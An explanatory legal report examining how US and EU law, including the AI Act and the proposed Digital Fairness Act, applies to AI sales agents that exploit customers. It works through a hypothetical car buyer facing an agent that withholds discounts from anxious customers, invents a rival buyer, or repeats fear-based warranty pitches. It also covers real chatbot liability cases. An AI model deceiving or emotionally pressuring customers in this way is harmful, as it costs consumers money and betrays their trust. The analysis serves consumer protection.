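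The largest American case about dark patterns concerned screens rather than conversations. In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership. The FTC said that Amazon buried details about cost and automatic renewal during sign-up and labelled the opt-out buttons misleadingly (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It also said that Amazon had deliberately made cancelling difficult.

The FTC sued Amazon under the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). ROSCA requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had violated at least one part of ROSCA, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025). The parties settled on 25 September 2025, the second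 day of a jury trial that was expected to last about 30 days, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to about 35 million customers, an average of $43 each. The maximum refund was $51, about a third of a year's membership (Fortune, 2025). The company denied wrongdoing, according to Storyboard18's *Amazon agrees to $2.5 billion FTC settlement over Prime 'dark patterns'* (2025). Because of the settlement, the jury never decided whether the designs themselves were deceptive.

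The case shows how small individual losses can add up to a sum worth suing over. But the FTC had two advantages that it would lack against Maya's dealer. Large numbers of customers went through the same screens, so it could use one design to support a claim about millions of people. It could also rely on a specific statute. The FTC can usually seek a civil penalty for a first offence only when the seller has broken a specific statute or rule, not just the general ban on unfairness.

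ROSCA applies whatever the interface, so a subscription company cannot avoid it by moving its cancellation page into a chat. If the company's agent answers each request to cancel with another question, offer or appeal to guilt, the company may be breaking the same rule that Amazon allegedly broke with its cancellation screens. ROSCA does not cover a car or warranty sold for a single payment.

### State law in 2026

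States have their own bans on unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2026 their attorneys general were using them against AI products. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The firm found that states were concentrating on companies that overstate what their products can do or expose consumers to harm, and particularly on AI marketed as a substitute for licensed professionals such as doctors and financial advisers. It called Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI, which offers chatbot characters, a landmark example.

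These cases show that a state can act without a new AI statute. They have little bearing on Version A, because they mostly concern what a company claims about its AI, and Maya's dealer makes no such claims. A dealer's conduct would more closely resemble the conduct in these cases if it presented its sales agent as an independent financial adviser.

Until recently, New York's general consumer protection law banned only deceptive practices. Arnold & Porter's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power* (2026) describes an Act of December 2025 that lets the attorney general also challenge unfair and abusive practices, the first substantial update of the statute in 45 years. The Act took effect on 17 February 2026 and covers businesses outside the state that serve New Yorkers, according to LexBlog's *New York's FAIR Business Practices Act Significantly Expands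 State Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

The Act applies beyond finance. If New York's courts read "abusive" as broadly as the CFPB once did, the state would be one of the few places in America where a regulator had a good case against Version A, even for a cash sale. But Maya would depend on the attorney general to bring it because, as Crowell & Moring's *Raising the Bar* (2025) explains, private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception. The firm advises companies to review their pricing and use of AI because of the Act.

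California's privacy law defines dark patterns and treats consent obtained through them as invalid, and Colorado has a similar rule. Both concern consent to the use of personal data, so they might stop an agent from nagging Maya into sharing her browsing history, but they don't stop it from pressuring her to buy a warranty.

Several states require some honesty about whether a customer is talking to a machine:

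- In California, since 2019, a company may not use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something.
- In Maine, under a 2025 law, a business must tell consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot if they might reasonably think it is human.
- In Utah, a business must generally disclose that its agent is AI when a customer clearly asks.

An agent like Quinn, which never identified itself as AI, could create legal trouble for a dealer in Maine. But an agent that identifies itself as AI from the start can still use Maya's fear, and she would not learn from any of these disclosures that it was estimating her mood.

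New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act comes closer to covering Version A. It took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a free-speech challenge from retailers. A business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that person's price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The law has exemptions, and a dealer that offers loans might try to claim the one for financial institutions. It is also unclear whether a mood that software infers during a chat, and does not store afterwards, is personal data about Maya.

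If the law does apply, the dealer may still charge her 11,400 euros. She would learn from the notice that an algorithm had used her data, but not that the data was her deadline or that a calmer customer had paid 10,800 euros. The notice might still be enough to make her open another dealer's website.

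## The EU's AI Act and proposed Digital Fairness Act

New York lets a dealer charge Maya more because of her data, as long as the dealer tells her an algorithm set the price. The European Union went further in its AI Act of 2024, which bans some manipulative AI. But the bans apply only when the manipulation does significant harm, and losing a few hundred euros probably doesn't qualify. The Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly don't cover a text chat like Maya's. In November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a Digital Fairness Act (DFA) that would do more about Versions B and C.

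### Manipulation that does significant harm

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The technique must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

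Maya can read every message, so nothing in her chat is subliminal. The invented rival in Version B is plainly deceptive. Version C is a less obvious case because its warnings are true, but it resembles examples in the Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). One example is a system that uses background sounds or images to make people more anxious, and another is a system that writes highly persuasive messages tailored to a person's data or weaknesses. The agent in Version A only quotes a price, which is hard to call a manipulative technique.

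Under the guidelines, "purposefully" can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback that happened to reward them, even if nobody wanted it to manipulate people. If a dealer's agent learned from sales results to frighten customers, the fact that the dealer never asked for this would therefore be a weak excuse.

Maya could show a distorted decision in Version B if she would otherwise have waited until morning, and in Version C if she would otherwise have left out the warranty. The dealer might cite one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), under which common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The recital helps the dealer only if consumer law allows what the agent did.

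The main obstacle to applying the AI Act's ban on deceptive AI is the requirement of significant harm. Financial harm counts, and under the guidelines regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Paying 600 euros too much for a car probably doesn't qualify, and neither does paying 900 euros for a warranty that has some value. In Version B, Maya may have lost no money, so the ban can fail to cover a plain lie by an AI system.

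A regulator might have a stronger case if it added up the losses. Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to a "group of persons", and an agent that overcharges 10,000 customers by 300 euros each costs them 3 million euros in total. The guidelines' mention of scale and cumulative effects supports this reading, but it is uncertain whether a court would treat many small losses as one significant harm.

### Which vulnerabilities count

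Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", but it doesn't list emotional state. The ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, though it again applies only if the exploitation materially distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

According to the guidelines, temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness does not count because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a). Fear of a breakdown would presumably be treated the same way. Maya's money troubles are a better argument, but her claim would be stronger if she had already lost the job she is trying to keep.

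One example in the guidelines of exploiting economic vulnerability is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. A lender's agent that detected panic in a heavily indebted customer and sold them a ruinous loan would be similar, and the loss could easily be significant. Fines for breaking either ban can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

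### When reading emotions is "emotion recognition"

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of their face. The words someone chooses are not biometric data, so the definition depends on what the software analyses rather than on what it concludes:

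| What the dealer's software analyses | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| The words in Maya's messages | No |
| The deadline she types | No |
| The rhythm of her keystrokes | Yes, according to the guidelines |
| Her tone of voice on the phone | Yes |
| A written transcript of the same call | Probably not |
| Her face on a video call | Yes |

Even where the definition applies, the Act's ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The guidelines give the example of a call centre, which may not use voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but the ban doesn't stop it from doing the same to its customers. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), emotion recognition is high-risk under the Act but "remains permissible".

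Since 2 August 2026, a dealer that analyses Maya's voice or face has had to tell her that it is using an emotion recognition system. Since then, providers of AI systems that talk with people, including by text, have also had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A European version of Quinn would therefore have to make clear to its customer that it was AI. As under the American disclosure laws, though, it wouldn't have to mention that it was inferring emotions from the messages.

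The duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, testing accuracy, keeping records and arranging human oversight. They were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses listed in the Act, including emotion recognition, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

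A dealer can avoid both the emotion notice and the high-risk duties by having its software read a transcript instead of listening to the caller's voice. It may lose little accuracy, since Chen and colleagues found that audio models infer emotion mostly from the words. The Act treats biometric inference as more intrusive, which makes some sense because people can control their words more easily than their voices. But that control doesn't protect a customer who doesn't know the dealer is using her words to estimate how she feels.

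### Personal data and personalised prices

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether software reads words or voices. If the dealer can link the label "urgent" to Maya, the label is personal data about her, even if it is wrong. The dealer needs a legal basis for creating the label, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs hers. It also has to tell her what it uses her data for. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* lists the GDPR's principles of fairness and transparency among the existing rules relevant to manipulative design.

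Hungary's data protection authority applied these rules to emotion inference in 2022. It fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros, for using software to estimate callers' emotions from recordings of customer service calls. The bank used the results to help decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The authority found the bank had not properly weighed its own interests against its customers' or told callers clearly what it was doing. The bank's aim was closer to helping unhappy customers than to overcharging them, so a dealer that used a similar score to withhold discounts would presumably have a weaker case.

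The GDPR's strictest protection covers special categories of data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, but not ordinary fear. If Maya writes that she has panic attacks, or the software infers an anxiety disorder, the dealer is handling health data and will usually need her explicit consent. The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Its examples include the automatic refusal of a loan, but failing to get a discount on a car probably isn't significant enough.

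The existing EU rule that best fits Version A is in the Consumer Rights Directive. Since May 2022, the directive has required traders who sell at a distance to tell consumers, before they are bound by the contract, if the price "was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". The dealer could argue that 11,400 euros is the list price for everybody and only the discount varies, but that argument seems weak because what Maya pays still depends on the software's assessment of her. If she buys in the chat and the agent hasn't told her that the price was personalised, the dealer has probably broken the rule.

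If she signs at the dealership instead, the duty doesn't apply, and she normally has no 14-day right to withdraw either. Even if she buys in the chat, the notice can be as uninformative as New York's. It may also come too late to change her mind if it appears among the other terms just before she confirms the order.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would replace

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is a proposal dated 11 November 2026. It would repeal the UCPD, carry over its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and add a chapter of new duties for digital markets. As a regulation, it would apply in all 27 member states without national laws to implement it. Maya would keep the arguments she has now. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that breaking any of the new duties would also be unfair in itself. If the dealer broke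 one, Maya wouldn't have to show that it applied pressure from a position of power.

The Commission estimates that the DFA and the enforcement rules proposed with it could save consumers up to 13.7 billion euros a year. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, notes that this figure includes the value of lost time.

*Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives academics' first reactions to the proposed Digital Fairness Act. Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, calls it the biggest reform of European consumer law in 20 years and thinks it fills gaps left by the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, and all of them would be binding by 2030 at the latest, according to the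 timetable that Busch and colleagues cite.

### A wider test of vulnerability

The UCPD lists three grounds for vulnerability, none of which fits Maya. Article 5(3) of the DFA would replace them with "disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance", where the misfortune or circumstance is serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, and not just fixed categories, can make people vulnerable.

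The new wording comes from the UCPD's factors for aggressive practices, so the question is again whether Maya's situation impaired her judgement. If it did, a judge could consider how a typical person in that situation would react to the agent, rather than how a calm, well-informed shopper would. This helps Maya most in Version C and does little for her in Version A, where she may be reasoning clearly from a weak position.

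Consumer and digital rights groups wanted the proposed Digital Fairness Act to go further. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, supports the proposal, and its *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) calls for clear red lines where websites exploit vulnerabilities. But BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had asked for a new definition of the average consumer that treats everyone as potentially vulnerable online. Under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights network EDRi, argues that financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness can all change how a person responds to a seller.

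Technology companies object that the new test is already too wide. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, their trade association CCIA Europe calls the definition "vague, dynamic, and subjective" (Peters, 2026). CCIA worries most that traders would have to foresee which customers are vulnerable, and might monitor them more closely to find out. That would conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which companies should collect no more personal data than they need. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, raised the same conflict before the proposal came out.

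The objection has some merit for a shop that knows nothing about its customers' moods, but little for a dealer whose software already labels customers "urgent" and uses that label to set prices.

### Manipulative interfaces, and whether a chat is one

Article 10 of the DFA would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording comes largely from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, but Article 10 omits two limits on the DSA's ban. The DSA's ban binds only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, so it does not apply to a dealer's own website. It also excludes practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers, and the UCPD would usually cover a sales tactic aimed at consumers, even on a used-car marketplace.

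It is less clear whether Article 10 of the DFA covers what a sales agent writes. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. If the DFA's term means the same, the chat window on a dealer's website is an online interface. But Article 10 is about how traders design, organise or operate interfaces, and a court would have to decide whether that includes the agent's sentences.

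There is a good argument that a sales agent's messages are part of an online interface. In a chat, the customer sees products, asks for terms and says yes or no through the conversation. Running the agent is operating the software, and a sentence such as "Are you sure you want to risk it?" can have the same effect as a button worded to make the customer feel guilty.

However, a human salesperson could type the same sentence into the same window. If Article 10 covered only the agent's sentence, the legality of identical words would depend on whether a person or an AI wrote them. If it covered both, a rule about interfaces would apply to nearly everything a seller writes online, which may be more than the drafters intended.

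Phone calls and text messages are harder still, because the customer uses an ordinary phone and the dealer's software runs at the other end, so a dealer might move the warranty pitch from the chat to a call. Sibony and colleagues list a provision, Article 29, that would ban conduct undermining compliance with the new chapter. It might apply to a dealer that did this deliberately.

Lawmakers could settle whether the law covers conversations by mentioning them in the text. The DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (May 2026) recommended that consumer law cover "all influences, designs, and interactions consumers encounter online", which would clearly include chats.

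### Ten banned patterns

The DFA would also expand the UCPD's blacklist. Dolejš (2026), in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade press report, counts 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. These include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. Domínguez de Olazábal also lists fake notifications, repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately making it complicated to refuse.

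Version B fits the scarcity entry well. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) describes the target as false claims that products are almost sold out, and the agent falsely tells Maya that the only car of its kind is about to be sold. Under the existing blacklist, the dealer could argue that 17 hours is not a "very limited time", but a ban on false scarcity should make that argument irrelevant.

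The entry on repeated attempts would affect Version C even more. Once Maya has turned down the warranty, the agent would be trying to reverse her decision each time it brought up breakdowns again, even though what it said was true. Nobody would have to work out how much pressure an average consumer can withstand. But if she hesitates for an hour without ever saying no, there is no decision to reverse. An agent could exploit this by never asking a question that invites a clear refusal.

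This entry may most affect agents that answer cancellation requests. A customer who asks to cancel has already made a decision, and the agent's job is often to change it. Companies that charge a fee for every "saved cancellation" would have to limit how often their agents try to talk a customer out of cancelling.

CCIA warns that the same entry could ban useful reminders, such as repeated prompts to turn on extra login security. Security prompts and warranty pitches can look alike, since both may repeat a true warning to someone who has already declined, but only the warranty pitch earns the seller money when the customer gives in. Lawmakers could write this difference into the entry, though a company that sells security subscriptions would still be hard to classify.

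EDRi's *DFA position paper* (2026) had proposed a ban closer to Maya's case, adding "emotionally manipulative framing designed to pressure or distort decision-making" to the blacklist. This would cover Version C even before Maya had refused anything, but it would be much harder to apply than a ban on asking again, because much ordinary advertising plays on emotion.

The Commission could add new dark patterns to the list without a new law. If agents were found to time their warnings to moments when they detect fear in a consumer, the Commission could ban that tactic. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole blacklist, because unfair practices also change offline. As proposed, the power covers only digital design patterns, so the Commission probably could not use it to ban a discount rule like the one in Version A.

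### Prices and advertisements based on profiling

Article 13 of the DFA is the provision closest to Version A. It would ban prices personalised through profiling "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm", if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require the harm to be significant, so 600 euros might be enough.

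Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation or likely behaviour. Software that estimates urgency from Maya's wording is profiling her. A rule that only looks for a typed deadline is less clearly profiling, but it also evaluates her in a way, because the dealer uses it to predict that she will pay more.

The DSA already bans platforms from showing profiling-based advertisements to users they know with "reasonable certainty" to be minors, and CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) applies the same threshold to minors' personal data. The threshold is harder to apply to emotions than to age, because a date of birth can be checked but no document can confirm that a customer was too frightened to judge a price.

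Any high threshold would also let a dealer profit from an unreliable detector. In the earlier example, the dealer makes money if at least 57% of the customers it flags are really under time pressure. Suppose a court decided that reasonable certainty about a customer's state means being right 90% of the time. A dealer whose flags were right 80% of the time would then profit from them without "knowing" anything about a particular customer. Under Article 13, traders need not process extra data to find out who is vulnerable, so the dealer would have no duty to improve the detector. It would also have good reason not to, since a more accurate detector could meet the court's threshold.

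A court could reply that if a dealer is certain enough to charge someone 600 euros more, it is certain enough to be responsible for doing so. Maya also typed her deadline, which leaves little doubt about her circumstances. Her difficulty is again that the dealer must know she is *vulnerable*, which under Article 5(3) means that her circumstances impair her judgement. A seller can know that a customer is desperate and still argue that her judgement was not impaired.

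Article 12 would ban targeting advertisements through profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the recipient is a minor, or when the profiling uses special categories of data, such as health data. This would extend two DSA rules beyond platforms. The ban could cover Version C if the agent inferred that Maya had an anxiety disorder and pitched the warranty because of it, assuming that a message in a sales chat counts as an advertisement. Article 12 would not cover an agent that relied on ordinary fear.

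According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 omits this ban. It would have been the most direct way to address an agent that detects a consumer's fear and tailors advertising to it.

| Rule | A: withheld discount | B: invented rival | C: repeated warnings |
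|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Very unlikely | Unlikely, because the loss is small or nil | Unlikely at 900 euros |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Existing duty to disclose personalised prices | Probably broken if she buys in the chat | Not relevant | Only if the warranty's price is personalised |
| DFA, blacklisted patterns | No | Likely | Likely once she has refused |
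| DFA, Article 10 on interfaces | Unlikely | Likely, if it covers the agent's messages | Likely, on the same condition |
| DFA, Article 13 on prices | Possible, if her judgement is impaired | Only if the price is also personalised | Only if the warranty's price is personalised |

### Buying agents with a conflict of interest

Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act concern software that can make contracts for its user without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 would bind any trader that offers such software to consumers, including a shop with its own shopping assistant. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none, and could change that choice at any time.

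The agent in Maya's chat probably falls outside this rule because it can bind the dealer but doesn't buy anything on her behalf. If the dealer renamed it a "shopping assistant" and let it complete the order for her, the rule might apply, and she would at least get to choose whether the agent needed her confirmation.

Article 26 matters more if the consumer uses her own buying agent. If the company behind the agent is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation, even if she had told it to buy without asking. The assistant in the earlier example, which manages someone's budget for a year and then recommends a car for a commission, would have to make this disclosure. According to Dolejš, Busch sees the duty as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

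Maya learns from the disclosure who pays her agent but not whether it bargains well, and the disclosure doesn't stop the dealer's agent from looking for signs of urgency in what her agent writes. Article 27 would also ease some duties to provide information when software acts on both sides of a sale. Article 26 does not cover financial services, so an agent that arranged her car loan would not have to follow it.

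### Who could impose the 6% fine

The Commission, which can't directly enforce consumer law today, would impose the largest DFA fines. Under the new enforcement rules, it could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a "widespread infringement with a Union dimension". EU law currently defines this as a practice likely to harm consumers in at least two thirds of the member states that together have at least two thirds of the EU's population.

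A single car dealer will never meet that description, though a car marketplace or a subscription service might. National authorities would still deal with all other companies. In cross-border cases they handle together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, or 2 million euros if turnover figures are unavailable. CCIA complains that data protection, consumer and market surveillance authorities would all oversee similar practices under different laws. In Maya's case, it seems more likely that none of them would act, because each could reasonably decide that a 600-euro discount at one dealership was another authority's responsibility.

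## Who is responsible, and how exploitation could be proved

If an authority did take up Maya's case, the dealer might blame the software, as BMW Toronto did when it revoked Quinn's offer. Courts have so far rejected this defence when a chatbot gave customers false information. But some rules depend on what the seller knew about the customer, which is harder to prove when only the software detected her fear. In Version A, Maya also has to prove that she missed a discount nobody mentioned to her.

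### A business answers for its chatbot

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

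The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, warned other lawyers that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

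A higher court examined the problem more thoroughly in May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had asked the chatbot of a German beauty clinic whether its two directors, "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialist doctors. The chatbot said yes and gave them three specialist titles. They held none of these, and two of the titles don't exist. The association sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected each of the clinic's main defences:

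- The clinic said the chatbot acted autonomously. The court replied that the clinic had set the limits within which the chatbot worked. After the complaint, it had also easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter.
- The clinic said nobody could tell why the chatbot had given those answers. The court compared it to a program that drafts contracts without human involvement, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as its operator's conduct.
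- The clinic said an outside contractor had built and trained the chatbot, using only accurate texts. The court held that the clinic was responsible for its contractor too.
- The clinic said customers know that AI makes mistakes. The court saw no evidence of this and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

The court ordered the clinic to stop making these claims or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. It did not decide whether the result would be different if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question. That could matter in Version B if Maya had asked "somebody else wants this car, don't they?" and the agent had only agreed. The court allowed an appeal, so the ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

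DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two decisions as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. Both cases were about false statements, so they fit Version B best. The German reasoning also applies beyond false statements, because under German law a company's commercial conduct includes both acts and omissions. A withheld discount or a tenth warning would therefore also be the dealer's own conduct, though a court would still have to find it unlawful.

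### Seller, software vendor and model developer

Three companies may have shaped what the agent said to Maya, and each is likely to hold different evidence.

| Company | What it controls | Records it probably has |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Prices, discount rules and its own instructions to the agent | Sales, complaints and some or all of the chats |
| Software vendor | Emotion labels, filters and any training on sales results | Scores, software versions and results from many dealers |
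| Model developer | The general behaviour of the underlying language model | Model versions, training records and its own evaluations |

Maya would normally claim against the dealer first, because it sold her the car and is responsible for the agent. The dealer may recover what it pays her from the agent's vendor, depending on their contract, but that contract can't take away her claim.

The vendor might also be directly responsible. The UCPD's definition of a trader includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf, which could cover a vendor that runs the chats for the dealer. The argument is stronger if the vendor trained the agent on sales results and earns a fee for each sale. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation also applies to companies that put an AI system on the market and to those that use it.

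The model developer is usually the hardest of the three to hold responsible, because it supplied a general model and may never have heard of the dealer. Its position is different when it publishes the model's answers itself. *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet* (Belanger, 2026) reports a preliminary German ruling that Google is liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, which had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but they cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, not the loss from overpaying for a car.

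Dividing the work this way can leave nobody with all the facts. The vendor may know that it rewarded the agent for profit but not have read Maya's chat, while the dealer may have her chat but not know how the vendor trained the agent. Both could truthfully say they never decided to exploit frightened customers.

### Whose knowledge counts

Whether that excuse works depends on the rule.

| What Maya has to show about the dealer's state of mind | Examples |
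|---|---|
| Nothing | An order to stop a misleading or aggressive practice in the EU; deception under the FTC Act |
| Lack of reasonable care | Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* |
| That it knew of her weakness or should have noticed it | Dutch abuse of circumstances; Australian unconscionability |
| That it knew | Fraud; using a customer's known misfortune, as a factor under the UCPD; the DFA's proposed ban on harmful personalised prices |

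For the rules in the last two rows, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the dealer's when software ran the conversation. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) decided by a majority. B2C2's trading software offered the cryptocurrency ether at about 10 bitcoins each, far above the market price, whenever a crypto exchange had too few orders to show a normal price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine's exchange caused such a shortage of orders, and Quoine's system bought ether at B2C2's price on behalf of two customers. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake.

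Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended. The test was whether he had written the software to profit from prices that he knew, or had reason to know, only a mistaken trader would ever accept. He didn't have to foresee this particular mistake. The trial judge had found that he included the high prices mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so B2C2 won.

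A similar test would work well for a written rule in Version A, because whoever told the agent to withhold discounts from urgent customers meant to profit from people like Maya, even without knowing of her.

The test works badly if the agent learned from sales results, because there may be no such person. The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) describes as always giving the same output for the same input and being unable to develop their own responses. Even if a language model is set to give the same answer to the same chat every time, nobody wrote that answer or decided who should get it. The engineers chose a goal, such as profit per chat, and training produced the tactics. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for AI that might "have a mind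 of its own".

A second option is to ask what the company knew about its system's behaviour. The majority in *Quoine* left room for this by also counting what the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the contract was made. If the dealer reads a sales report showing that customers who mention deadlines pay 300 euros more, and keeps the agent running to collect the extra money, it knows enough, even if it never asked for that result. A letter from a consumer association could also give it that knowledge for every later sale.

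This option's weakness is that it rewards dealers for not examining the figures. Courts treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, but a busy dealer who never looked may not have ignored anything deliberately. A standard based on what the dealer should have known would cover more cases. The Hamm court said that, even if carelessness had been required, the clinic should have foreseen before launch that customers would ask about its doctors' qualifications and that the chatbot might invent an answer. A dealer can similarly foresee that an agent rewarded only for profit may learn to press anxious customers.

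The third option is to treat the software's inference as the dealer's own knowledge. If a salesperson noticed Maya's fear and used it, the dealer could hardly claim ignorance, and the dealer profits in the same way when software detects the fear. However, the software's label for a customer's emotion can be little better than a guess. This option also would not cover an agent that responds to fear without recording a label, so vendors would have a reason to build agents that way.

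Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, suggested a test that does not depend on labels. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. B2C2's programmer had effectively answered this the next morning by emailing Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In Maya's case, the question would be whether an honest salesperson reading the chat would have realised that she was too frightened to judge the warranty.

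The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human in the middle of a trade between computers, since both sides had chosen to trade without one. That objection is much weaker here, because Maya was a human typing her own messages and may not have known that no human was reading them. Lord Mance's test would probably help her most in Version C, where the pressure builds over many messages that anyone can read.

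### What Maya can show by herself

In Versions B and C, the chat is already good evidence. Moffatt won with a screenshot, and the consumer association in the Hamm case needed only the answers to three plain questions. In Version B, Maya can't prove that the rival buyer didn't exist, but she may not have to, because under the UCPD a court can require a trader to back up a factual claim and can treat the claim as false if the trader doesn't.

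In Version A, her screenshot shows a polite agent quoting a price. European data protection law lets her ask the dealer for a copy of her personal data, which should include the label "urgent" if the dealer stored it. But she has no right to see what other customers paid.

*Moffatt* suggests one way round this. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, although it was in the best position to do so. The tribunal accepted the figure of 380 dollars per flight that Moffatt said an employee had given by phone. A court could likewise ask the dealer what Maya would have paid without the label, and accept her figure if the dealer didn't answer. She would first need to give the court some reason to suspect that her price depended on her urgency.

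According to Osborne Clarke, the European Commission has asked for views on reversing the burden of proof when consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting information about a trader's wrongdoing. ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres, has argued that individual consumers and under-resourced authorities shouldn't have to gather the evidence in subscription cases. Traders could reasonably object to having to prove that each of thousands of chats was fair. One compromise would be to shift the burden only after a test had found a suspicious gap in prices.

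### How a paired test works

In a paired test, an investigator sends matched enquiries to the same agent and compares the offers. For Maya's dealer, it could work like this:

1. Write pairs of enquiries about the same car that differ only in their signs of distress. One customer is "looking for a car", and the other "can't go through another breakdown".
2. Send both enquiries close together, in random order, from accounts with no history.
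3. Follow the same script in both chats, including when to ask for a discount and when to start saying goodbye.
4. Record the final offer, and compare the averages only after finishing all the chats.

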